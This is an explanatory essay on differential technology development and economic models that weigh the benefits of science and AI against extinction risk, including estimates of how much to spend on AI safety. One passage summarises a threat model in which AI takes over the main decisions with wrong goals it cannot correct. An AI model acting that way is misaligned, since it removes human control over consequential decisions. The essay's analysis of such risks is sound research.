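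Defenders also benefit from getting the tool first. If they reach an effort of eight while attackers are still at five, the number of usable flaws is 1.0 instead of 2.5. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that automated tools may lead both sides to the same flaws, which would help defenders. But defenders keep their advantage only if they find flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions, where a small army leaves gaps in its line and a large one can cover the whole border. Missile defence is an exception. If there is one interceptor per missile and each works 80% of the time, two out of ten missiles get through on average, or 20 out of 100. Increasing both sides' arsenals always helps the attacker, because the defender never covers every path. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, so it is unclear which pattern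 applies to the risk Bostrom's proposal most often concerns. A few broad vaccines could cover a limited set of possible pathogens, but vaccines might never catch up if attackers can keep designing new pathogens.

A shift towards defence can also make things worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, and worst when offence has a moderate one, because they then pay for large armies and still fight large wars. A defensive invention that reduced a large offensive advantage to a moderate one would therefore leave both worse off. Nielsen gives the example of Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield. It would have protected Americans, but many analysts thought it would make war more likely, because a country that can block retaliation is less deterred from striking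 first.

### Vaccine platforms and pathogen surveillance

A vaccine platform is a standard method that lets manufacturers make a vaccine for a new disease by changing one component. It directly shortens the time between a pathogen appearing and a vaccine becoming available. The platform can also be developed before anyone knows which pathogen is coming, so part of the protection arrives before the threat.

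The risk that vaccine research also helps someone make a dangerous virus depends on how the vaccine platform works. Jonas Sandbrink's doctoral thesis, *Panoptic dual-use management* (2023), uses viral engineering for vaccine design as one of its main cases of dual-use research, meaning research that people can use for protection or for harm. Someone who learns to make a harmless virus carry a vaccine past the immune system may learn something about making a dangerous virus do the same. Sandbrink mentions proposals for vaccines that spread by themselves among wild animals, and suggests non-viral delivery as a safer substitute. Funders can therefore avoid some of this risk by choosing which vaccine platforms to support.

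Nielsen points out that a vaccine can be used as a weapon if an aggressor immunises its own population before releasing a disease. He still thinks vaccines are clearly protective on balance. This risk applies mostly to vaccines that an army develops in secret, since a vaccine available to everyone gives no side that advantage.

Pathogen surveillance covers activities with very different risks. Testing wastewater reveals an outbreak earlier, whatever the pathogen, and an attacker can learn little from it about how to start one. Searching wild animals for viruses that might infect people could give vaccine makers a head start, but it could also give an attacker a list of candidates. The thesis treats wildlife virus discovery as another dual-use case. The list is useful to an attacker as soon as researchers publish it, but the head start helps only if somebody develops vaccines against the newly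 found viruses. If vaccine development is slow, virus discovery can increase the danger before it provides any protection, even though everyone involved has good intentions.

### DNA synthesis with screening

DNA synthesis lets laboratories order genetic material instead of extracting it from organisms. It helps both vaccine makers and people designing pathogens, which is why the advice in the earlier two-sector example depended heavily on k. Screening, in which a supplier checks each order for dangerous sequences, is a safety technology. Sandberg argues that it must do more than compare orders with lists of known pathogens.

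AI makes screening DNA synthesis orders more urgent. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) distinguishes language models, which can give non-specialists information and help in the laboratory, from biological design tools, which help specialists create new molecules and organisms. A design tool could produce a harmful sequence that resembles nothing on a screening list of known threats. Screening also has to be built into benchtop synthesisers, because they move production from a few companies into many laboratories.

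*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* provides a way to calculate the effect of wider access. In the earlier example, doubling the growth rate of science raised large organisations' lead over small ones from 22% to 48%. If AI gives small organisations half the capabilities they would normally lack, the same doubling raises the lead only from 10% to 19%. Cheap benchtop synthesis would similarly raise that fraction, while effective screening would lower it.

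DNA synthesis with screening is dangerous compared with no synthesis but protective compared with unscreened synthesis, so its classification depends on the decision someone faces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unscreened synthesis raises the hazard rate by 0.4% of its value and screened synthesis raises it by 0.1%. A government that could keep synthesis off the market would lower the hazard rate but lose the benefits of synthesis. If companies are going to sell synthesis anyway, faster work on screening reduces the increase from 0.4% to 0.1% and places little burden on vaccine makers.

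### Nuclear power

Nuclear power directly reduces air pollution and climate change by replacing fossil fuels. The technology can also spill over into weapons, because plants that enrich uranium for reactors can enrich it for bombs. Its effect on the hazard rate depends on where the facilities are. A new reactor adds little to the danger of war if the country already has nuclear weapons, but an enrichment plant could help a country without them build its own.

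People who agree on all this can still disagree about which risks are existential. Someone who thinks climate change could end civilisation has a strong reason to count nuclear power as protective. Someone who considers climate change very harmful but not existential may give more weight to a small increase in the risk of nuclear war, at least under the growth models' definition of catastrophe.

The balance also changes as other substitutes for coal improve. Sandberg reports that the price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number shipped, so ten doublings reduce it to 11% of its starting price. As solar power gets cheaper, a nuclear programme replaces less additional coal, but the programme's connection with weapons stays the same. *Differential technology development* (2022), the first version of Sandbrink and colleagues' paper, claims that differential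 development can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology. Solar power supports this claim, since it took off long after fossil fuels had spread everywhere.

Slowing a technology can also prevent people from finding safer versions of it. Nielsen thinks public opposition probably stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by raising their cost, which left many designs unexplored. Some of those designs might have been harder to turn into weapons programmes.

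### Faster computer chips

Computer chips affect existential risk almost entirely by speeding up other work, including drug design, climate modelling, weapons research, the search for software flaws and, above all, AI. A modeller would have to add up dozens of effects of different sizes, some raising risk and others lowering it, and an error in the estimate for AI could outweigh all the other effects.

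ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc* (2025) reports that Buterin's January 2025 update proposed a "soft pause" built into hardware, which could cut the computing power available worldwide by 90 to 99% in an emergency. In Gan's equation, where AI research depends on the square root of computing power, such a cut would slow research to between 10% and 32% of its previous speed. By the same equation, chips ten times as powerful would make AI research about three times as fast.

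The effect of faster chips on whether powerful AI or its safeguards arrive first depends on whether they speed up protective work as much as AI development. Automated testing of AI systems can use extra computing power, but writing laws and negotiating treaties mostly can't. Faster chips would therefore speed up powerful AI more than the institutions meant to control it. Someone who believes AI systems can do most safety research themselves would expect a smaller difference, or even one that favours safety.

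Chip production can be unusually easy to control. Nielsen notes that the Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and that the United States pressed it to restrict sales to China. People in the industry told him the machines are surprisingly hard to copy, and he thinks copying them could take well over a decade. A government can therefore affect who gets the fastest chips even if it can't decide whether faster chips are good.

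### AI safety research that makes models more useful

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* quotes Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's recommendation that progress on AI safety should outpace progress on AI capabilities. This applies Bostrom's proposal to two kinds of research on the same technology. But some research belongs to both kinds. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it less likely to give harmful advice and much more pleasant to use, so more people pay for it.

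Suppose that AI powerful enough to be dangerous is ten years away and reliable methods of controlling it are twelve years away. A research project brings the control methods forward by a year, but it also makes AI more profitable, which attracts investment and brings dangerous AI forward. If dangerous AI arrives six months sooner, the gap shrinks from two years to 18 months. If it arrives 18 months sooner, the gap grows to two and a half years, and the safety project has increased the risk.

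A safety method that also makes models more useful can spread more easily. If customers prefer the safest model, companies have a commercial reason to adopt the method, and the safe model substitutes for more dangerous ones. A method that makes models safer but less useful does not spill over into capabilities in this way, but companies may not use it. Classifying a piece of safety research as protective or dangerous would require knowing how soon developers would have found it anyway and how much additional investment it attracted.

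### Order of arrival

Quantum computers will eventually be able to break most of the encryption in use today. Sandberg gives this as a clear example of a danger that depends on the order in which technologies arrive. If everyone switches to quantum-resistant encryption before quantum computers become that powerful, these machines will do little damage to secrecy, whether that happens in ten years or thirty.

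In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom makes a broader version of this argument about technologies that are all dangerous. If people are going to develop both superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best human minds in practically every field) and advanced nanotechnology, such as tiny machines that copy themselves, he thinks the order in which they arrive matters more than the timing. Developing superintelligence first has an advantage, because a safe superintelligence could help control nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe.

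Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI and nanotechnology each carry a one-time 20% risk of catastrophe if people face them without help. The table shows the chance of surviving both, depending on how AI changes the risk from nanotechnology if it comes first.

| Risk from nanotechnology after AI | AI first | Nanotechnology first |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to 2% | 78% | 64% |
| Stays at 20% | 64% | 64% |
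| Rises to 40% | 48% | 64% |

Bringing both technologies forward by 20 years would change none of these numbers, whereas reversing their order can make a large difference. But Bostrom's preferred order is better only in the first row. Nielsen thinks that row is far from certain, because AI could help people build dangerous nanotechnology more than it helps others defend against it.

The argument also does not show that AI should come as soon as possible. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that delaying AI gives safety researchers more time, but also gives other dangerous technologies more time to arrive first. In the first row, having nanotechnology come first lowers the chance of survival by about 14 percentage points. If each year of delay carries a 5% chance of that happening, a year of delay lowers the chance of survival by about 0.7 points. Delay is then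 worthwhile as long as each year of safety research lowers the risk from AI by more than that. The paper predicts that the yearly benefit of safety research will shrink, so it favours some delay but not centuries.

Bostrom favoured promoting superintelligence in 2002, but Nielsen doubts that many people would now count it as protective. Nielsen wonders whether the classification changed because people talked more about the dangers of nanotechnology in 2002 and talk more about those of AI now. If so, experts may be classifying technologies partly by which danger they are thinking about at the time.

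### Evidence that could settle a classification

Sandberg argues that a technology's effects are easier to predict when the danger comes from its defining feature, when it improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly enough for people to watch what happens. Before anyone had built a nuclear bomb, physicists could tell that it would be far more destructive than a chemical one. But in the 1960s, Soviet censors saw no military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, so they allowed him to publish it. American engineers later used it to design stealth bombers.

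Researchers could collect better evidence on several of the hard cases fairly cheaply. They could send DNA suppliers disguised test orders and count how many get through, and they could check how often virus discovery has led to a vaccine. For software, the important question is how often attackers and defenders find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite a 2017 study that found little overlap, which they call the most sophisticated study of the question, though not conclusive. If it is right, both sides are near the top of the table of software flaws, where better tools favour attackers. The study predates today's AI tools, so researchers would have to repeat it to find out whether the overlap is still small.

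Evidence about order is much harder to find, because nobody can observe when a technology would have arrived without a particular grant. Nielsen suggests prediction markets and historical studies of which inventions were unexpectedly harmful or helpful. He also wants independent groups to repeat each assessment regularly, since a protective technology can become dangerous, or the reverse.

Evidence can't settle every disagreement about which technologies are protective. Two people could agree that a surveillance system would prevent one attack in ten and still disagree about whether to build it, because one of them fears a permanent dictatorship more than the attack. Brain-computer interfaces raise the same problem. Nielsen has heard some people call them obviously protective, because they could help humans keep up with AI, and others call them obviously dangerous, because they could let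 a company or government control their users.

Sandbrink's thesis proposes a way for funders to act without first settling whether every technology is dangerous or protective. Reviewers would give virology projects a dual-use score, and funders would use it as a tiebreaker between projects of similar scientific merit. This requires only a rough ranking of projects by danger. A wrong score would sacrifice little scientific value, because the two projects were about equally good.

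Sandberg argues that having many independent funders helps protective technologies, because only one of them has to recognise a good project. For the same reason, having many funders makes it more likely that one of them will fund a dangerous technology by mistake. If ten funders consider a harmful project and each has an independent 10% chance of mistaking it for a protective one, the chance that at least one funds it is 65%.

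## Estimates for general science and for AI

Economists have tried to compare the benefits and dangers of science as a whole, and of AI, by estimating both in the same units. This replaces the step of classifying a technology as dangerous or protective. Like the planner in the growth models, these economists look for the highest expected welfare, so they may recommend a technology that makes extinction more likely.

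### A year of science

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024), a research fellow at the funder Open Philanthropy, asks whether the world would be better off without one year of scientific research. He credits science with a quarter of the 1% annual growth in income that comes from new technology, so a lost year eventually leaves everyone 0.25% poorer. He also credits it, directly or through higher incomes, with 56% of the rise in life expectancy, so the lost year shortens each person's life by about ten weeks. He assumes that a discovery takes 20 years to become a technology and that the technology takes another 54 to reach the average person in the world.

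He assumes that the danger comes sooner, when small groups become able to engineer pandemics in about 15 years, and that everyone's yearly chance of dying then rises by an amount d. He calls this period the time of perils, using the phrase more narrowly than Thorstad does. A year without science delays the start of the period by one year.

For a rough estimate, he imagines a parent whose child is born as the period begins. Skipping a year of science spares the family one year of added danger. If d is the chance that this danger kills the child, and so prevents the grandchild's life, skipping the year avoids an expected loss of 2d lifetimes. But it also forgoes improvements to the grandchild's life of 0.125% from higher income and 0.261% from living longer. The two sides are equal when d is about 0.19%. In his fuller model, which tracks survival by age, science is worth having as long as d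 is below 0.13%. COVID-19 killed about 0.1% of the world's population in 2021, so the added danger would have to be at least that deadly every year to outweigh the benefits of science.

Clancy bases his estimate of d on the 2022 forecasting tournament. Up to 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, estimated the chance of an engineered pandemic by 2030, 2050 and 2100 after debating the questions with specialists, including 14 in biosecurity. To convert their answers into yearly risks, Clancy makes further assumptions, for example that a pandemic that kills between 10% and 99.9% of people kills 20% on average. In the table, the return is the welfare gained from spending a dollar on science, relative to giving it to someone who earns $50,000.

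| Forecast | Extra deaths per year (d) | Extinction risk per year | Return, ignoring extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new danger | 0 | 0 | 69 |
| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | 0.00016% | 68 |
| Biosecurity experts | 0.0385% | 0.023% | 48 |

Counting deaths alone, faster science is still beneficial on either group's forecasts. Extinction risk can reverse that result, because extinction also destroys the future. Clancy measures the value of that future in years of the whole world's present welfare. On the superforecasters' figures, a year of science is worth about 11 days of that welfare. Dividing this gain by the yearly extinction risk shows that it disappears if the future is worth about 19,000 years. On the experts' figures, the gain is about eight days and the threshold is only 95 years. Someone who expects another thousand years at today's population and living standards would therefore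 want faster science if they trust the superforecasters and slower science if they trust the experts. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters and puts the return on science at about 70.

The answer also depends on how soon AI transforms the world. He assumes a 2% chance each year, most of it from AI, of a change so large that past trends are no longer a guide. Benefits that arrive in 74 years then count for 22% of their value, because the old trends may not last that long. If the yearly chance were 5%, they would count for 2%, while the weight on a danger 15 years away would fall only from 74% to 46%. The highest acceptable d would then fall to about a sixth of its previous value, putting it below the experts' forecast.

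This acceleration is not neutral in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's sense. Extra science brings forward the start of the dangerous period but not its end, which comes from some outside change. If it brought both forward by the same amount, the world would spend no extra time in danger. The forecasters expect some improvement. The experts put the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills over 1% of people at 0.35% before 2050 and 0.05% afterwards. Clancy also considers that the dangerous knowledge may already be published, in which case pausing science would give up its benefits without preventing any of the danger.

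Better-targeted research can reverse the conclusion in cases where extinction risk makes faster science look harmful. If the dangerous period has a 2% chance of ending each year, it lasts 50 years on average. Starting it a year early adds one year of danger. If that year's research also lowered the danger by a fraction r throughout the period, it would remove the equivalent of 50r years of danger, so total danger would fall if r were above 2%, however large the danger is. Clancy expects such effects to be small, and 2% would be a large effect for one year of ordinary science. But a programme of pandemic defence that brought the danger forward by only a month would reduce total danger if it lowered the danger by more than about 0.17%.

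### Jones's gamble on AI

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a paper he published in final form in 2024, asks how long people should run an AI that makes them richer but might kill them all. In the simplest case, consumption grows at rate g while the AI runs, and the yearly chance of extinction is δ. When people turn it off, both the growth and the danger stop. He treats all the growth and risk as arriving at once, so the discount rate drops out. Running the AI a little longer is worthwhile as long as

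$$\delta\, v(c) \le g,$$

where v(c) is the value of a year of life in years of consumption. This value is about six in the United States today. He sets g at 10%, about five times the normal rate, and tries values of 1% and 2% for δ, which he describes as "completely made up".

When δ is 1%, people should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. If γ is one, the value of a year of life rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold first, which takes 40 years and carries a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is two, consumption has to rise by only 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4% risk. When δ is 2%, people should use the AI only while a year of life is worth less than five years' consumption. It is already worth six, so they should never turn the AI on.

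Poorer people would accept more risk. At a γ of two, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at two and a half years of their own consumption, so they would accept the 2% risk for a while.

Jones then replaces the yearly danger with a single gamble. Society either continues with 2% growth or adopts an AI that might kill everyone immediately but otherwise brings permanently faster growth. The table gives the largest chance of extinction that the planner would accept.

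| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is two or three, even infinite consumption justifies little risk, because Americans are already fairly close to the maximum welfare that consumption can provide. Longer lives can justify much more risk, because each extra year is worth about as much as the one before. If AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years. At a γ of two, that would justify a 26% chance of extinction even with no increase in growth.

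This result depends heavily on the assumption that death rates would never improve without AI. If ordinary medical research would achieve the same reduction 30 years later, the acceptable risk falls from 29% to about 15%, because AI's benefit is then only that the reduction comes sooner. A safer medical technology that could deliver most of the gain would lower the acceptable risk further.

In the model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is also no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree, and that counting extinction as worse would lower the acceptable risk. Caring more about the future does not necessarily make the planner more cautious. With very little discounting, a γ of two and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk is 3% if AI does not change death rates and 91% if it halves them. It is higher in the second case because the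 planner values additional people and, with birth rates fixed, lower death rates make the population grow faster permanently.

### When the planner refuses AI

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a much stricter answer in *The Economics of p(doom)*. In the main case of their April 2026 version, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, the discount rate is 3% and γ is 1.5. The planner develops AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. If extinction is certain but delayed, the planner develops AI only if extinction is at least 196 years away. If the hazard rate keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner never develops AI. The acceptable chance of immediate extinction is 45% when γ is 1, but about one in 87,000 when γ is 2.

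Jones would accept 4.9% at a γ of two, over 4,000 times as much. The difference comes mostly from the value of life. The results in *The Economics of p(doom)* imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life is no better than death, which would put that amount at about a dollar a year. A year of life is then worth about 430 years' consumption at a γ of 1.5, compared with six in Jones's model and four in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's. If it were worth six years' consumption, with everything else unchanged, the 0.28% limit would rise to about 16%, and certain extinction would have to be only 63 years away. The case for refusing AI therefore depends on a value of life far above the usual estimates.

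The risk forecasts to compare with these limits are no more certain than the limits themselves. Growiec and Prettner break the risk into four probabilities: that AI becomes able to do all economically valuable work better than people, that it takes over the main decisions, that its goals are wrong from the start, and that it can't correct goals that turn out wrong later. With each at one half, the chance of doom is about 19%. They know of no survey that has asked experts for the four components, so they choose values that roughly reproduce people's overall guesses. The AI researcher Yann LeCun's guess is below 0.01%, while Yudkowsky's is above 95%. Growiec and Prettner put the superforecasters' estimate at 0.38%, just above the 0.28% limit but far below the 16% limit.

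### Waiting until AI is safer

Tom Houlden (2024), in a forum post also called *The AI Dilemma*, extends Jones's first model by letting the economy grow by 2% a year without AI and letting people delay AI to make it safer. Ordinary growth makes running the risky AI less attractive. With growth under AI (g) at 10%, annual existential risk (δ) at 1% and risk aversion (γ) close to one, the optimal time to keep running the AI falls from 37 years to 15. With γ at two, the planner no longer runs it.

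Houlden then tests a six-month pause that lowers the yearly danger from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, with AI growth at 30%. The pause raises welfare only when γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the danger to 0.9%. The largest gain is 3.27% of the value of the future, and the losses in other cases are around 0.4%.

He also looked for the best length of pause when the danger falls steadily while people wait. If it falls at 10% a year, a 13-year pause reduces a yearly danger of 1% to 0.27%. His original table showed no benefit from any pause at higher values of γ. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind the table. The code had found local optima instead of the best choices overall, and the corrected version finds worthwhile pauses that the original missed. The original table therefore isn't evidence that a cautious planner should avoid pausing.

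In Jones's single-gamble model, a pause can be worthwhile when γ is two. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10%, about twice what the planner would accept, and safety work reduces it by about 10% a year while the economy grows at 2%. The best plan is to wait about 23 years, by which time the risk is down to 1%. If the risk starts at 3%, the best wait is seven or eight years. If it starts at 1%, the planner does not wait, because the loss from a year's delay outweighs the gain in safety.

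### How much to spend on AI safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes the arrival of AI as given and asks how much society should pay to reduce the danger. The planner's best choice satisfies

$$\frac{s}{1-s}=\eta\times\delta\times V,$$

where s is the share of GDP spent on safety and δ is now the total chance of extinction. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage fall in δ from a 1% increase in spending. V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, about 180 if a life is worth $10 million. With δ at 1% and η at 0.01, which he considers a low value, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so s is also about 1.8%.

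His full model makes η depend on how much society has already spent. He assumes a 1% risk over the next decade, half of which no amount of spending can remove, and assumes that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. This calculation counts only people alive today. Including one future generation of the same size raises the best share to 29.5%.

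Such large numbers follow from the value usually placed on a life. If a life is valued at $10 million, a 1% risk of death is an expected loss of $100,000, which is more than a year of American GDP per person. The United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

The effectiveness of spending matters almost as much as the size of the risk. The best share falls to 5.9% if money can remove at most a fifth of the risk, and to 7.2% if a year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part. Jones also ran ten million simulations with random values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the other main inputs. The best share averaged 8.1% but was zero in a third of the simulations, usually because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

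Jones has no firm evidence for either the risk or the effectiveness figure. In March 2025 his rough calculation used a risk of 1% and an effectiveness of 0.01. His slides for a July talk used a risk of 0.1% and an effectiveness of 0.1, which gives the same 1.8%. By October he had gone back to the first pair and was making a more modest claim. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) says it is easy to justify spending a third of 1% of American GDP, about $100 billion, and asks whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety work. Even $100 billion is about a thousand times Shulman and Thornley's older estimate of actual spending.

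*The Economics of p(doom)* supports still larger sums. With γ at one, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Correcting the value of life so that a year of life is worth six years' consumption lowers this figure only to about 80%, a much smaller effect than the correction has on the decision to develop AI. But these figures are the most the planner would give up for guaranteed safety. No such guarantee is available, so a safety budget has to allow for research that fails.

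### A tenfold error in the danger

All these studies either take their estimates of the danger from forecasters or assume a figure. An error of a factor of ten would not be surprising, since the biosecurity experts' estimate of yearly extinction risk is about 140 times the superforecasters'. The table shows how the main results change if the true danger is a tenth of the assumed figure or ten times as high. The rows for science exclude extinction.

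| Question | Assumed danger | Answer at a tenth | Answer as assumed | Answer at ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is faster science worthwhile? (Clancy, superforecasters) | 0.0021% a year | yes | yes | yes |
| Is faster science worthwhile? (Clancy, experts) | 0.0385% a year | yes | yes | no |
| How long to run AI, γ = 1 (Jones) | 1% a year | 940 years | 40 years | never |
| How long to run AI, γ = 2 (Jones) | 1% a year | 27 years | 4.5 years | never |
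| Share of GDP for AI safety (Jones) | 1% in total | nothing | 15.8% | about 40% |

Only the first row gives the same answer throughout, and it leaves out extinction. With extinction included, the threshold for the value of the future would fall from 19,000 years of present welfare to about 1,600 if the dangers were ten times what the superforecasters estimate. The experts' threshold would rise from 95 years to about 1,300 if the dangers were a tenth of what they estimate. Someone who values the future at a million years of present welfare should oppose faster science even if either group's estimates are divided by ten, unless faster science also shortens the dangerous period or makes it safer.

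The decision to run AI changes completely, but the limit on total extinction risk in Jones's result is more durable. When γ is two, the planner never accepts a total risk above about 5.4%, whatever the growth rate and the yearly danger. When γ is three, the limit is 2.9%. A lower yearly danger lets people run the AI for longer, but they then grow richer, value their lives more and stop before the total risk gets much higher. These limits apply to AI that brings only wealth. There is no comparable limit when γ is one. At a yearly danger of 0.1%, the planner then runs the AI for 940 years and accepts a 61% chance of extinction. Consumption would by then have multiplied by more than $10^{40}$, so the formula is a poor guide to anyone's preferences.

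The case for spending on AI safety may be stronger than the last row suggests. In Jones's model, the best budget is zero once the risk falls below about 0.24%, because even the first dollar is not very effective. At a risk of 0.1%, it buys 42 cents' worth of safety. Shulman and Thornley are far more optimistic about the first measures. They estimate that a budget of 0.06% of GDP cuts the risk by about 5%, while Jones's formula gives a cut of only 0.2%. If they are right, and if AI safety offers similar opportunities, the first dollar buys about ten dollars' worth of safety even at a risk of 0.1%. A small budget would then still be worthwhile after a tenfold cut in the risk, though a budget of 15.8% of GDP would not.

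## How profit and policy set the direction of research

A safety budget reduces risk only if it draws people into protective research, and most commercial researchers work where their employers expect to make a profit. The theory of directed technical change explains how prices, market size, past knowledge and policy determine which fields research goes into. The economist John Hicks introduced its central idea in 1932, when he argued that if labour or a raw material becomes expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Economists have since used the theory to argue that a temporary policy can permanently redirect energy research. If this were also true of technologies that threaten human survival, Bostrom's proposal would be much easier to carry out.

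### What an inventor earns in each field

*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) identifies two forces that determine which inventions are most profitable. The price effect draws inventors towards fields whose products are scarce and therefore expensive. The market size effect draws them towards fields with many users, because an inventor can sell the same idea to all of them.

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, applied the theory to energy. In their model, scientists improve the machines that produce either a clean input, such as solar power, or a dirty one, such as coal power. If the chance of success is the same in both fields, a scientist who works on clean technology can expect to earn, relative to one who works on dirty technology,

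$$\frac{R_c}{R_d}=\left(\frac{p_c}{p_d}\right)^{1.5}\times\frac{L_c}{L_d}\times\frac{A_c}{A_d}.$$

Here p is the price of each input, L is the number of workers who use the machines, and A is the average quality of the machines. Knowledge matters because each success improves a machine by a fixed percentage, so the same effort produces a larger gain in a field that is already advanced. The exponent 1.5 follows from assuming that machines account for a third of income.

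Prices and market size depend on how advanced each field is and how easily buyers can switch between the two inputs. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures this ease of switching. If clean energy becomes 1% cheaper relative to dirty energy, buyers use about σ% more of it relative to dirty energy. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above one, like two ways of generating electricity, and complements if it is below one, like cars and tyres.

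Suppose clean machines are half as good as dirty ones. The table shows each part of the formula, leaving out a small effect of the current year's research.

| Elasticity σ | Price effect | Market size | Knowledge | Clean reward relative to dirty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.26 | 0.5 | 1.26 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.79 | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

The price effect and the knowledge effect cancel out in every row, because worse machines make the product dearer by just enough to compensate the inventor. Market size therefore decides the outcome, and the formula reduces to

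$$\frac{R_c}{R_d}=\left(\frac{A_c}{A_d}\right)^{\frac{2}{3}(\sigma-1)}.$$

If σ is above one, buyers shift to the more advanced and cheaper input. Its market grows, which draws more scientists to that field and extends its lead. If σ is below one, research in the less advanced field pays better, because the economy needs both inputs and the scarcer one limits output. Scientists then work on the less advanced field until it catches up.

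### Clean and dirty technology

Acemoglu and his co-authors assume that dirty technology starts well ahead and that clean and dirty inputs are substitutes. Every scientist therefore works on dirty technology, its lead widens, and dirty output grows without limit. The environment can repair some damage each year, but if its quality ever falls to zero, it never recovers. They call this an environmental disaster. Without intervention it always happens in the model, because each scientist takes the better-paid work and neither the scientists nor their customers pay for the damage.

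A government can prevent the disaster by subsidising clean research until clean technology is far enough ahead to attract scientists without the subsidy. Whether that is enough depends on what happens to dirty output afterwards.

| Elasticity σ | Dirty output after research switches | What prevents disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 or more | Stops growing or falls | A temporary research subsidy, if the environment starts in good enough condition |
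| Between 1 and 1.5 | Keeps growing | Permanent regulation or taxes |
| Below 1 | Has to grow if the economy grows | An end to economic growth |

In the middle row, better clean technology has two opposing effects. It draws workers away from the dirty sector, but it also makes the dirty input relatively scarce, which raises its price and encourages its production. If clean technology improves by 2% a year, dirty output eventually falls by about 2% a year at an elasticity of 3, where the first effect is stronger, but rises by about 0.3% a year at 1.25, where the second is stronger.

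Acemoglu and colleagues consider a high elasticity realistic for energy, because solar electricity can do the same work as electricity from coal once people can store and transport it. They did not estimate the elasticity, but tried values of 3 and 10. They found that the market can sometimes avoid disaster without policy intervention if the dirty input uses a resource that is running out, because the resource's rising price pushes research towards clean technology. This gives little reason to expect the market to prevent disasters from engineered pathogens, because making them depends mainly on knowledge, which does not run out.

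### A subsidy that tips research

Suppose again that clean machines are half as good as dirty ones and that σ is 3. Whichever field the scientists work in improves by 2% a year, and the other does not improve. The government pays a subsidy to anyone who invents a better clean machine, set as a percentage of their profits. The table shows the smallest subsidy that is sure to bring every scientist into clean research.

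| Years of clean research | Clean quality relative to dirty | Clean reward without subsidy, relative to dirty | Subsidy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 154% |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 95% |
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 30 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 15% |
| 36 | 1.02 | 1.02 | none |

A 100% subsidy at the start would be too small to move any scientists into clean research, because clean research would still pay less than dirty research, and the gap would keep growing. If the government stopped subsidizing clean research after 20 years, all the scientists would return to dirty research. After 36 years, it could end the subsidy permanently, because clean technology would be more profitable by then.

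If the government waits ten years before subsidizing clean research, dirty technology improves in the meantime. The initial subsidy then has to be about 230%, and the government has to keep subsidizing for 46 years. Clean research becomes self-supporting in year 56 instead of year 36, so each year of delay postpones this by an average of two years.

Acemoglu and his co-authors calculated the cost of delay in their larger simulation, which defines disaster as six degrees of warming. The table gives this cost as an equivalent percentage cut in consumption in every period.

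| Delay | σ = 10, discount rate 0.1% | σ = 10, 1.5% | σ = 3, 0.1% | σ = 3, 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 8.5% | 0.69% | 2.3% | 0.04% |
| 30 years | 16.5% | 0.79% | 5.5% | 0.20% |

Delay greatly reduces welfare for a patient planner but barely reduces it for an impatient one facing a low elasticity of substitution. In the last column, the best policy is to wait about 50 years before moving research to clean technology. The case for acting at once therefore depends on patience, at least when the two inputs are not very close substitutes. The columns with the low discount rate apply to people who care as much about distant generations as about their own.

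### Why the best policy also includes a tax

A research subsidy does little about the pollution that people produce while clean technology catches up. In the simulation with an elasticity of 3 and a low discount rate, all research moves to clean technology immediately, but clean inputs take over 100 years to supply 90% of the total. The best policy therefore adds a tax on dirty production to limit damage while the subsidy builds the knowledge needed to reduce it in the long run.

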